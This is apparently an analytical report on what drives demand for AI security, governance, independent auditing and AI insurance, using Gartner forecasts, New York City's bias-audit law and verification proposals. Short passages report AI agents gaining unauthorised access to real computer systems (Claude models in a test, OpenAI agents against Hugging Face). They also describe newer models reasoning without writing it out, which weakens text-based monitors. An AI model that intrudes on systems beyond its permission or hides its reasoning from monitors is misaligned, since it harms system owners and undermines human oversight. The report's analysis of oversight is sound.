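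Arora has a product to sell, but the timing of purchases supports the general point. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, cite a report in The Information that companies were moving security budgets from older software to AI tools. The report traced the rush to Anthropic's spring announcement of Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. No law enacted that spring required companies to respond.

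Most of that money goes on defending ordinary computers against attackers who use AI, rather than on securing a company's own AI. Two founders interviewed by Dotan and colleagues were buying this kind of defence. Erik Bernhardsson of Modal, which sells computing infrastructure for AI, said it had partly replaced expensive security consultants with AI models. Jean-Denis Greze of Town, which makes an AI assistant, said constant security monitoring used to be too expensive but was now worthwhile. In the buyer's formula, Δp went up because attacks became easier, and c went down because AI made monitoring cheaper.

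Another founder said that many of the flaws these tools fix are in old systems. Spending might therefore jump while companies fix them and then fall back. Insurers had a steadier market for sprinklers because cotton dust was a continuing fire hazard in mills.

Cybersecurity is older than AI security and suggests how the mix of motives could change. Companies first bought it to protect themselves from threats, and contracts and laws later gave them more reasons. Since 2004 the big payment card networks have had a joint security standard, which shops that take cards must follow under their agreements with their banks. Business software companies routinely pay accountants for a security report known as SOC 2 because large customers ask for one. Starting with California in 2003, American states began to require companies to tell people when hackers had stolen their data, which made breaches more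 expensive.

A single purchase can serve all of these purposes. A retailer that buys a monitoring system may be afraid of thieves, bound by its card contract and subject to a state privacy law, and the invoice won't show how much it spent for each reason. In cybersecurity, protecting the buyer, satisfying the buyer's customers and obeying the law mostly call for the same product, so it is a poor example of a market without mandates.

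Companies don't yet have many of those extra reasons to buy AI security. The AI security market's growth since 2024 is therefore better evidence of voluntary demand than today's cybersecurity market, though older security rules already cover some buyers, such as banks.

### Governance platforms after the EU's delay

In February, Gartner forecast that sales of AI governance platforms would reach $492 million in 2026 and more than $1 billion by 2030, based on the spread of regulation. It also forecast that new AI rules would cause $1 billion of compliance spending by 2030. Since the two 2030 figures are about the same, Gartner seems to have treated nearly all platform sales as compliance spending.

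The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules from August 2026 to December 2027 or later was a chance to test whether demand depends on regulation. In August, about a month after the delay took effect, Gartner estimated 2026 governance spending at $275 million, 44% below its February estimate.

The postponement probably doesn't explain that gap. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, so it was no surprise by February. The August figures also imply that companies spent about $155 million on governance platforms in 2025. To reach $492 million, spending would have to triple in a year and then, on the February forecast, grow by only about 19% a year until 2030. Gartner more likely counted different things in the two estimates, though it gives no explanation.

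Growth rates are more useful here. Gartner expects spending on governance platforms to rise by 68% in 2027, the same as for AI application security. If European buyers had shelved their plans, the forecast for governance should be lower. But these are forecasts, not sales figures, and Gartner may have applied similar growth rates to every segment. Growth in 2027 also fits the view that regulation drives sales, because companies will be preparing that year for the December deadline.

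The delay might have had little effect, for two reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that Brussels had only gained time. A company that believes this would still expect to have to comply, just later. Europe also accounted for only about 30% of 2025 sales, by MarketsandMarkets' estimate.

Older rules also create demand. Sheeran (2026) argues in *Regulated industries are already ahead of the AI Act* that regulated sectors have moved faster on responsible AI than the Act requires. According to MarketsandMarkets, banks are the biggest buyers of governance tools, because supervisors have long expected them to document and check the statistical models they use. Banks would keep buying these tools if the AI Act were delayed, but they do so to satisfy other rules, so their purchases shouldn't count as voluntary.

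Commentators have mostly told companies to carry on. Bartoletti (2026), in *The AI Act's longer runway is an opportunity to build governance*, argues that governance has to outlast shifting deadlines. MarketsandMarkets says that the EU's changes are "adding urgency" to the choice of vendor. It's hard to see how a later deadline makes a purchase more urgent, and a publisher that would describe any change in the deadline as a reason to buy offers little evidence about buyers.

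The EU's AI Act requires documentation, human oversight and an assessment. MarketsandMarkets also claims that companies can meet the EU's requirements only with a governance platform, which would mean that the Act in practice mandates buying one. But a company with few AI systems could keep the records in software it already owns. Gartner itself advises companies to consider whether their existing reporting tools would be enough. By its count, large enterprises used an average of eight compliance products in 2025.

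Some demand for governance platforms comes from companies that use them to follow two voluntary frameworks, one from the American standards agency NIST and the other ISO 42001, the AI counterpart of the environmental standard that Ford and General Motors pushed their suppliers to adopt. If big customers start to insist on ISO 42001, governance platforms could sell well without any new law. For now, regulation, in force or expected, probably accounts for most of their sales, and postponing one deadline by sixteen months probably did not change buyers' minds about whether the rules were coming.

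### From $1 billion to $276 billion

Forecasts of the size of these markets vary widely. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* forecasts nearly sixteen times as much spending on governance software in 2030 as Gartner's February figure. ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030* describes a forecast by the research firm Dell'Oro, and Grand View Research's *AI Trust, Risk And Security Management Market Size, Share & Trends* gives a similar total for a differently named market. The largest number comes from the investment firm Juniper Ventures and is cited in *Assuring growth*, a British policy paper by Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024).

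| Forecaster | What it counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, February 2026 | AI governance platforms | Over $1 billion in 2030 |
| Grand View Research | AI trust, risk and security management | $7.4 billion in 2030 |
| Gartner, August 2026 | Securing AI, including governance | $7.7 billion in 2028 |
| Dell'Oro | AI systems security | Nearly $8 billion in 2030 |
| Forrester | Off-the-shelf AI governance software | $15.8 billion in 2030 |
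| MarketsandMarkets | Governance, monitoring, filters and attack testing | $17.3 billion in 2032 |
| Juniper Ventures | AI assurance technology | $276 billion in 2030 |

The estimates differ largely because the firms define the market differently. MarketsandMarkets includes security products that Gartner would put outside governance. Dell'Oro starts its market from virtually zero, while Gartner puts 2026 spending at $2.8 billion, so Dell'Oro must be counting far fewer products as AI security.

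Juniper's definition is by far the broadest. According to Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, it covers software, hardware and services for managing the risks of AI, including technologies that are in their infancy or do not exist yet. These fall into five areas: aligning AI systems with their developers' goals, securing them, auditing them, managing their risks, and authenticating AI-generated content and AI agents. To grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, the market would have to more than double each year on average.

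Forrester's forecast offers a rough check on Juniper's. Forrester expects governance to take 7% of all spending on AI software in 2030, which implies a total of about $226 billion. Juniper's forecast for the market in making AI safe is larger than that total. Juniper also counts hardware and services, so the two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, but for both to be right, assurance would have to take an implausibly large share of the world's AI spending.

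Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways calculate that British firms could earn about £18 billion in 2030 if they won 8.5% of the market Juniper forecasts, the same share they had of cybersecurity in 2022. The British government's own projection is about a third of that, £6.5 billion by 2035, up from a little over £1 billion, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth*.

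The forecasters have an interest in predicting a large market. Juniper invests only in AI assurance, according to DNV, which has put $2.5 million into Juniper's second fund. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wanted the British government to subsidise the industry. Grand View charges $4,950 or more for its report, and few people would pay that for a report on a small market. Gartner sells advice to both buyers and vendors, so it has some reason to be careful and some reason to be optimistic.

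*Assuring growth* is more useful for explaining what causes demand than for estimating its size. Although it cites the $276 billion figure, it describes current demand for some of these technologies as weak and doesn't expect the market to develop without government help. It predicts that compliance rules will drive demand, as emissions standards drove British investment in climate technology.

### Which harms the products cover

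A company's reason to pay depends on who would suffer the harm.

| Harm | Who bears it | What the company can buy | Its own reason to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff paste trade secrets into a public chatbot | The company | Controls on staff use | Strong |
| A thief tricks its agent into leaking customer data | The company and its customers | Filters, agent monitoring | Strong |
| Its hiring system unfairly rejects people | Applicants | Governance platform, bias audit | Depends on the law |
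| Its agent damages another firm's computers | The other firm | Agent monitoring | Depends on liability |
| Someone uses a public AI model to help make a biological weapon | The public | Almost nothing | Close to none |

Security tools that companies buy to protect themselves can also protect outsiders, just as sprinklers in cotton mills saved workers as well as cotton. A monitor that stops an AI agent from sending data to outsiders may also stop it from attacking them. But the buyers choose the settings, and they have little reason to slow an agent down to prevent harm they would never have to pay for.

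Governance platforms address some harms to people outside the company more directly. New York City requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit before they use automated hiring tools, and vendors have built products for that law. Without the requirement, an employer could lose a good applicant to a biased tool and never know, while the applicant would lose a job. Harms like this are the standard argument for a mandate, and a good part of the platforms' market comes from addressing them.

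Neither product can prevent the last harm in the table. A company that uses a chatbot for customer service can't make the underlying model refuse to help a terrorist elsewhere, and wouldn't gain by paying for it. Only the model's developer can do much about this harm.

### Developers who build their own

AI developers spend heavily on safety tools but make many of them in-house. From February 2026, Anthropic tried to automate the search for jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It wanted the system to match the combined findings of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. In October it said it had met this goal, nearly three months early, after comparing the system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026)). No rule required Anthropic to do this, and companies that sell automated attack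 testing now have one fewer obvious customer.

Developers can also see activity inside their models that outside sellers can't. Most outside monitors of commercial models read the text that goes in and comes out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that reading text may become less effective, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that inspect the activity inside the model. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on models in use are already based on such tools, though the team doesn't think the tools are reliable enough to be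 the main defence.

An outside firm could build this kind of monitor for a closed model only if the developer gave it access to the model's internals. Anyone can inspect an open-weight model, because users can download it and run it themselves. This helps explain why Palo Alto agreed to pay $4.5 billion in shares for Applied Compute, which helps companies adapt open-weight models to their own data. Arora said Palo Alto couldn't supervise an application it hadn't trained, because it wouldn't know how the application was supposed to behave. Palo Alto plans to train a second AI to watch each application. It expects Applied Compute to bring in more than $1 billion a year by fiscal 2029, but customers will be paying for training as well as supervision.

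Outside sellers keep some other advantages. A company that uses models from several developers may want one set of controls for all of them. It also has to decide which of its agents may issue refunds or open payroll files, and the model's developer doesn't know the answer. Palo Alto's identity business, which manages permissions for people and software, earned 23% more in the latest quarter than a year earlier, and Arora attributes much of the increase to AI agents.

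The developers are also becoming competitors in security. Dotan and colleagues expect cyber-defence to become a major business for OpenAI and Anthropic, and they note the irony of buying protection from companies whose models helped create the threat. Kovacs's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) lists Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere among the companies that announced significant security deals in October 2026.

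AI developers' own spending on safety gives everyone else only limited protection. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for a test, and a mistake in an outside firm's test environment let them reach the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes Anthropic made the following month. The owners of those systems could have bought better security for themselves, but they could not have bought a product that let them make Claude safer. For that they depended on Anthropic's conscience, its concern for its reputation and any fear it had of courts and legislators.

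Those motives were strong enough for Anthropic to publish the incidents and start fixing the causes. They might be weaker at a developer with less reputation to lose, and outsiders can't easily tell how well any developer's private tools work. A developer can build its own filters and monitors, but it needs outsiders for an independent assessment. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*).

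## Independent testing and certification of AI

Companies can test their own AI systems, but customers and courts have reason to doubt a clean result from the system's owner. An outside tester's opinion is more believable. Few companies seem to buy one without being asked, and a New York City law that required employers to buy one has led to few published audits.

### What an outside tester sells

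Some testers are consultants who train a client's staff and help it set up procedures for checking AI. Others use technical tools to measure whether a system is accurate, fair and lawful. The client usually gets a report. Some testers also certify systems, declaring that they meet a set standard.

Auditing hiring software is one of the simpler cases. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software puts forward 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The auditor divides the women's rate, 40%, by the men's, 50%, to get an "impact ratio" of 0.8. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of unequal treatment, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025, *Auditing the Audits*).

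Testing the most advanced models is harder because testers must look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before anyone uses the models. Pratt argues that trusted outsiders should run these tests before a model's release.

The company that developed or uses an AI system usually pays to have it tested. An audit doesn't prevent harm by itself. The company benefits if it fixes a fault the tester finds, or if the report persuades someone who matters, such as a large customer. If nobody asks for the report, the company gets only the fault-finding, which its own staff may be able to do more cheaply.

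Companies may also be reluctant to let testers in, because a thorough test can require exposing a model's internals, its training data or confidential documents. Sometimes the company buying the test can't grant access. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York's law, points out that most employers lease their hiring software, so neither they nor their auditor can see the vendor's code and data.

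Liability can also discourage testing because an audit, unlike a sprinkler, might create evidence against the company that commissions it. Suppose an employer thinks an audit has a 20% chance of revealing bias, and that this would add $500,000 to its legal costs. The audit then adds $100,000 to the employer's expected legal costs, on top of the auditor's fee. The employer may therefore choose not to audit, which *Null Compliance* calls "deliberate ignorance". Governments could remove this deterrent by promising not to use a voluntary audit against the company that published it, but no federal body has offered New York employers that protection.

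### How much testing companies buy

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners, concluded in March 2026 that demand for independent assurance falls short of its value. Pratt, who works there, lists four causes:

- regulators haven't made clear what they expect;
- companies know little about what independent testers can offer;
- they worry about exposing proprietary systems;
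- they know little about the risks of new kinds of AI.

According to the report, regulation, liability and market expectations drive demand. In all three cases, someone other than the buyer asks for proof.

That month the organisation held a workshop on assurance at a summit in Glasgow, where 52% of attendees called low demand one of the biggest gaps in the field. Asked which policy was most promising, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose public registers of AI uses and systems for reporting incidents, a difference of about four people. Insurance and legal protection for tested systems were less popular.

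The summit drew assurance experts, researchers, policymakers and practitioners. Sellers of assurance know how many customers approach them, so their view that demand is low deserves weight, but their preference for legislation deserves less because a law would bring them customers. Nobody at the workshop polled the companies that had decided not to buy. Sellers also contributed to the report. Phil Dawson of Armilla, which sells AI insurance, took part in a 2025 workshop that informed it, according to Wahl (2026) in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*.

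In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked practitioners how the AI assurance field could grow as governments lost interest in regulating AI. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace* reports that the institute thought companies might buy assurance to protect their reputations, win customers' trust or reassure investors, but the practitioners said these incentives were too weak without regulation and, in particular, clear rules on liability. One practitioner, who worked on certifying AI audits, thought the most direct way to grow the field was to make audits compulsory.

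The institute cites the three-point seat belt as an example of a market leading the way. A Volvo engineer designed it in 1959, and Volvo let its rivals copy it. Britain then required carmakers to fit seat belts from 1965 and drivers to wear them from 1983. Volvo invented the belt without a legal requirement, but the example is much weaker evidence that most carmakers and drivers would have adopted it without one.

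Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 officials and suppliers for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They found a strong desire for testing but a patchy market for outside testers, even though armed forces and intelligence agencies might seem the likeliest voluntary buyers because a faulty AI system could kill their own people.

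| Buyer | How it tests AI | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Mostly in-house, with outside tools for specialist checks | They adopted AI early, had the skills and found few outside suppliers |
| Armed forces | A mix of in-house and outside testing | They lack staff and secure computing |
| Police | Early stage, with some routine tests outsourced | Skills and attitudes to risk vary between forces |

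Buyers who hire outside testers want specialist skills and an independent view, and some expect to save money. One complaint was that AI vendors assess their own products. Buyers who test in-house can avoid the slow vetting of new suppliers and the risk of sharing confidential data. Buyers also struggle to tell good testers from bad because nobody certifies the testers, the same problem Akerlof described with used cars. They often adapt their own procedures instead.

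Much of this demand comes from official policy, which can bind a ministry about as firmly as a law binds a company. But the interviews suggest that an organisation can care a lot about safety and still buy little outside testing.

### A billion-pound estimate

The British government's projection of £6.5 billion by 2035 is more optimistic. It comes from *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a report the government commissioned from Frontier Economics. The report estimates that AI assurance adds £1.01 billion to the British economy, measured as the value of the industry's output minus the goods and services it buys from others. The projection assumes that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, which works out at about 18% a year from 2024. Karner and colleagues also quote a figure of £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers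 to adopting AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year.

The £1.01 billion estimate is a poor measure of demand for independent testers. Karner and colleagues, drawing on the same study, include AI developers and diversified firms as well as specialists among the suppliers, and consulting and training among the services. The estimate also doesn't separate work a regulator required from work a client chose.

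Frontier Economics' interviewees thought that supply lagged behind "possible demand" and that both were below their potential. "Possible demand" probably means what companies would buy under better conditions rather than what they buy now, so this probably doesn't contradict Partnership on AI's finding.

The study names four barriers, which it identified from the market's characteristics and economic theory:

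- **Information asymmetries:** one side of a sale knows more than the other, as when a client can't judge a tester's skill.
- **Positive externalities:** some of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay, such as the job applicants whom a fairer system treats better.
- **Uncertainty about the AI market:** buyers and sellers can't plan well for products that may soon change.
- **Coordination failure:** each company may wait for others to move first, for instance in agreeing on a common standard.

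Better information about testers' quality could reduce the first barrier, and the study suggests accrediting products and professionals. But that information would not give employers a reason to pay for benefits that go to applicants. Where demand is weak because of this, it calls for a subsidy, liability or a mandate, and New York City tried a mandate.

### New York City's bias-audit law

In late 2021 New York became the first city to require bias audits of commercial hiring software when it passed Local Law 144. Enforcement began in July 2023 after two delays. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

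*Null Compliance* reports the first large check of compliance with the law. Five months after the law took effect, 155 students looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to job candidates from 13 (3%).

The study's title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the other 95%. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. So two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer without a posted audit may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be breaking the law. Some may have commissioned an audit and then decided that publishing it was too risky.

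Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. The reports came from about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all of that software. The law requires a new audit each year, but the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

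Eleven auditors did this work. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced about a fifth of the reports, and BABL AI produced 16%. If each report cost $50,000, which is a guess and probably too high, the auditors earned $2.2 million in sixteen months, an average of $200,000 each. They may have done other audits that employers never published, but the published work alone would support only a small industry.

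The quality of the audits was also uneven. In 83% of them, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Auditors may use test data when there are too few real records, and some used a program to generate random scores, which don't measure how the software treats real people. The law also lets an auditor pool records from several employers and jobs. Suppose a tool puts forward 60% of men and 30% of women for one job, and the reverse for another. If 100 men and 100 women apply for each job, the pooled rate is 45% for both sexes and the impact ratio is a perfect 1, though it is 0.5 in each job. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

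The law requires an audit but sets no result that the software must achieve, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. The law's designers hoped that applicants would avoid unfair employers and so push vendors to improve, but an applicant who needs a job may not look for the audit or have much choice after reading it.

### Why the mandate did not create a market

At $1,500 a day, the penalty for one violation that lasts all year is $547,500. If an employer sees only a 1% chance of paying that, the expected cost of ignoring the law is $5,475, which may well be less than the price of an audit. Publishing a bad result could also invite a discrimination suit.

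The true chance of paying was probably lower than 1%. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action at the time of writing. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same companies.

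The department relied mostly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to test how it handled complaints, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that software rejected them.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department denied there was evidence of widespread violations and said it lacked resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violators without first receiving complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt expect firmer enforcement, but they work for DCI Consulting,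 which sells the audits.

New York City employers now have more reason to expect enforcement of the law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has run the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in 2026 with a larger budget and more staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. A measure introduced in the New York City Council calls for a study of how such tools affect employees. If audits multiply in 2027 while the text of the law stays the same, that would be good evidence that employers were responding to enforcement.

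Montgomery County also hardly enforced its smoke alarm law, yet 94% of homes had an alarm five years later. A mandate depends more on inspectors when buyers gain less from the product. Families who obeyed the smoke alarm law got protection from fire for a few dollars, while employers who obey New York's law get a public document that could be used against them.

### Testers who do not live on sales

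Some of the best-known testers of advanced AI don't need paying customers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two organisations to investigate, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Governments do similar work at taxpayers' expense. Britain's AI Security Institute tests developers' models, and the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, tests facial recognition for the police.

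These testers could hold back commercial firms in two ways. A developer has little reason to pay for work that a respected nonprofit will do with donor funding. Free tools can also replace paid ones. For example, GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has published free software for storing AI models with the documents that describe them.

But New York's experience suggests that free rivals are not the main reason for weak demand. The leading auditors there were commercial firms, and few employers published an audit even though the law required them to hire an auditor. Weak demand is easier to explain for the most advanced models. Most of the benefit of finding out that a model could help a terrorist goes to the public, so developers have little private reason to pay for testing, and donors and governments are paying for a public good. Public testers can also be customers. The National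 Physical Laboratory, for example, subcontracted its facial recognition work to a private company.

Grants funded by AI wealth aren't fully independent of the industry. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects this wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Stan observes that independent scrutiny of the leading developers would then depend on how highly investors value them. A donor who owns AI shares could also lose money if a grantee publishes a damaging report. Such a donor might still fund the work, since many care about safety for reasons beyond their shares.

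### Creating the customers by law

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed that governments create the demand for oversight and leave private firms to supply it. They first published the idea in 2019 and set it out at length in Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*. It works as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a low rate of accidents in driverless cars.
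2. Private regulators apply for a licence and must show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and each company picks one.
4. The regulators compete on price and on how little they get in their clients' way. They might write rules, or build software that continually checks a bank's AI.
5. The government audits the regulators to see whether they are achieving the outcome.

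Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators can't turn their aims into technical rules quickly enough, while industry bodies that write their own standards make political choices they weren't elected to make. Under their scheme, elected governments would choose the goals and private regulators would find the methods. They expect these regulators to invest in new ways of checking AI that the public sector is unlikely to build.

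New York's law made employers buy audits, but it set no required outcome and barely checked the auditors' work. In Hadfield and Clark's example, a firm that wanted a licence to regulate hiring software would have to show that it could prevent discrimination.

The nonprofit Fathom has turned a related idea into model legislation for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Weil describes four attempts to put it into law, which would create demand in different ways.

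| Proposal | What it would do | Kind of demand | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, US House | Make the largest developers retain licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers | Mandate | Introduced in July 2026 |
| SB 813, California | Shield developers from injury claims if they met an accredited private body's standards | Liability-driven | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Connecticut pilot | Let the state approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help in court | Liability-driven | Enacted in spring 2026 |
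| Virginia study | Have a state commission examine the model | None yet | Under way |

The FRONTIER Act would do the most to create paying customers. It began as part of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The stand-alone bill would impose duties that grow with the developer's size, including risk plans, incident reports and independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Fathom (2026) welcomed it as the most complete federal framework for independent verification so far.

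In September, the AI bills that House committees had cleared were still waiting for a floor vote. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will lapse.

Even if the bill passed, it would create only a small market. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said it focuses on a handful of companies. If five developers each paid $20 million a year, verification would bring in $100 million. That is about a fifth of Gartner's February estimate of 2026 spending on governance platforms, and a little over a third of its lower August estimate. Each IVO would also depend heavily on one or two clients.

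Federal policy is moving in the opposite direction. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to curb the states' power to regulate AI. On 29 September 2026 he hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House for the signing of a voluntary safety pact. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself on Safety* (2026) describes investors and founders celebrating the hands-off approach, and concludes that the country is further from governing AI than it was a few years ago.

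A pact like this affects sales of testing even though it isn't binding, because companies that expect no law have less reason to prepare for one. In 1959, carmakers offered to fit crankcase devices, partly hoping to slow regulation, but California legislated anyway. OpenAI's endorsement of a federal audit bill suggests that some developers still support a mandate. Large developers may prefer one national rule to many state ones, and they can afford auditors more easily than smaller rivals.

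### Certifiers whom developers pay

Weil argues against letting developers choose and pay their own IVOs, partly by comparing IVOs to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that issued securities paid the agencies to rate them and could take their business elsewhere, so the agencies had an incentive to give generous ratings. An IVO that wants repeat business would face the same pressure, so competition would make IVOs worse instead of improving them as intended.

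Weil thinks a legal shield such as SB 813's would worsen the problem. A developer that might have to pay for harm has an incentive to reduce risk in any way worth the cost. Once a certificate protects it, its main incentive is to do whatever earns the certificate.

New York offers some evidence, though not proof, that auditors are lenient. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that gave tools pass marks on various standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which it had failed a tool in any respect, but employers may have withheld the failures. Auditors in general did publish unflattering numbers, and more than half of all the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The law set no penalty for such numbers, so publishing them carried little risk. Auditors would face more pressure to be lenient if a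 bad result could stop a product launch.

Supporters of IVOs reply that the government would license the certifiers and revoke the licences of any that graded too easily. Weil objects that this needs a public body with the expertise to challenge technical judgements and the independence to resist powerful companies. A government with such a body would have much less need for private certifiers.

The objection that officials lack the expertise to judge certifiers is strong for some harms and weaker for others. If the required outcome is a low rate of fraud in a bank's transactions, officials can count the fraud without understanding the AI, and they will be able to spot a lenient certifier from the figures within months. Catastrophes are so rare that a certifier that wrongly clears a dangerous model may look just as good as a careful one for years, so officials would have to judge its methods.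 The factory mutuals, by contrast, could compare sprinkler systems because mills caught fire often enough to give them hundreds of cases.

Partnership on AI suggests that testers should form professional bodies with published ethical standards, complaints procedures and the power to expel members. That could help where a tester's peers can recognise poor work, and the threat of expulsion would matter more if the law accepted only members' reports. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), an August essay on the FRONTIER Act, argues that even the Act's audits fall short, and that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

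The remaining option is to make certifiers pay when their certificates are wrong. Weil would do this by requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer judging a developer's safety would also pay for the developer's accidents, as the fire insurers behind UL once did.

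## Insurance against harm from AI

Insurers got mill owners to buy sprinklers decades before building codes required them. Insurers that cover AI could similarly encourage safety by turning away careless clients or charging them more. A few companies now sell AI cover on roughly those terms, but their policies are small and most businesses have not bought one. Many ordinary insurers are trying to exclude AI losses from their existing policies.

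### What insurers sell

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline had to honour it. An insurance policy bought for another purpose, such as cover for professional mistakes, can cover losses like this because its wording doesn't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though the co-authors include Weil and staff of large insurers and AI developers.

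Munich Re, a German insurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, according to Weil. This cover works like a warranty. For example, a software company might promise that its fraud detector will catch 95% of fraud, and the insurer would pay if it caught less. Underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, now back policies for losses from chatbot errors.

Specialist start-ups look more closely at their clients' safety. Armilla tested AI systems for several years before it launched liability insurance in April 2025, and it uses similar tests to decide whom to insure. *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (Buckley, 2026), a summary of a panel that included Armilla's Phil Dawson, reports that Armilla has refused applicants with immature controls and risks it couldn't assess. Armilla often sends them to advisers or sellers of governance platforms, so its refusals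 can bring customers to other safety companies.

AIUC revises its safety standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, every quarter. To be certified, a company needs safeguards against invented answers, such as filters that check replies against source documents, and its agents must pass outside tests. Another start-up, Harbor, raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026)).

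Dedicated AI policies pay out at most $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe them as expensive, hard to get and often narrow. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google for $110 million, more than twice that limit, over false claims in its AI search results.

In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, over 90% of business leaders wanted cover for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. For a company that pays $100,000 a year in premiums, 10% more is $10,000. If its insurer expected to pay out 60% of that in claims, the extra $10,000 would cover a 0.6% yearly chance of a $1 million loss.

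Saying yes to a survey doesn't commit a company to buying insurance, however. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to underwriters, told Hinton that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies (*AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026).

### Insurers that leave AI out

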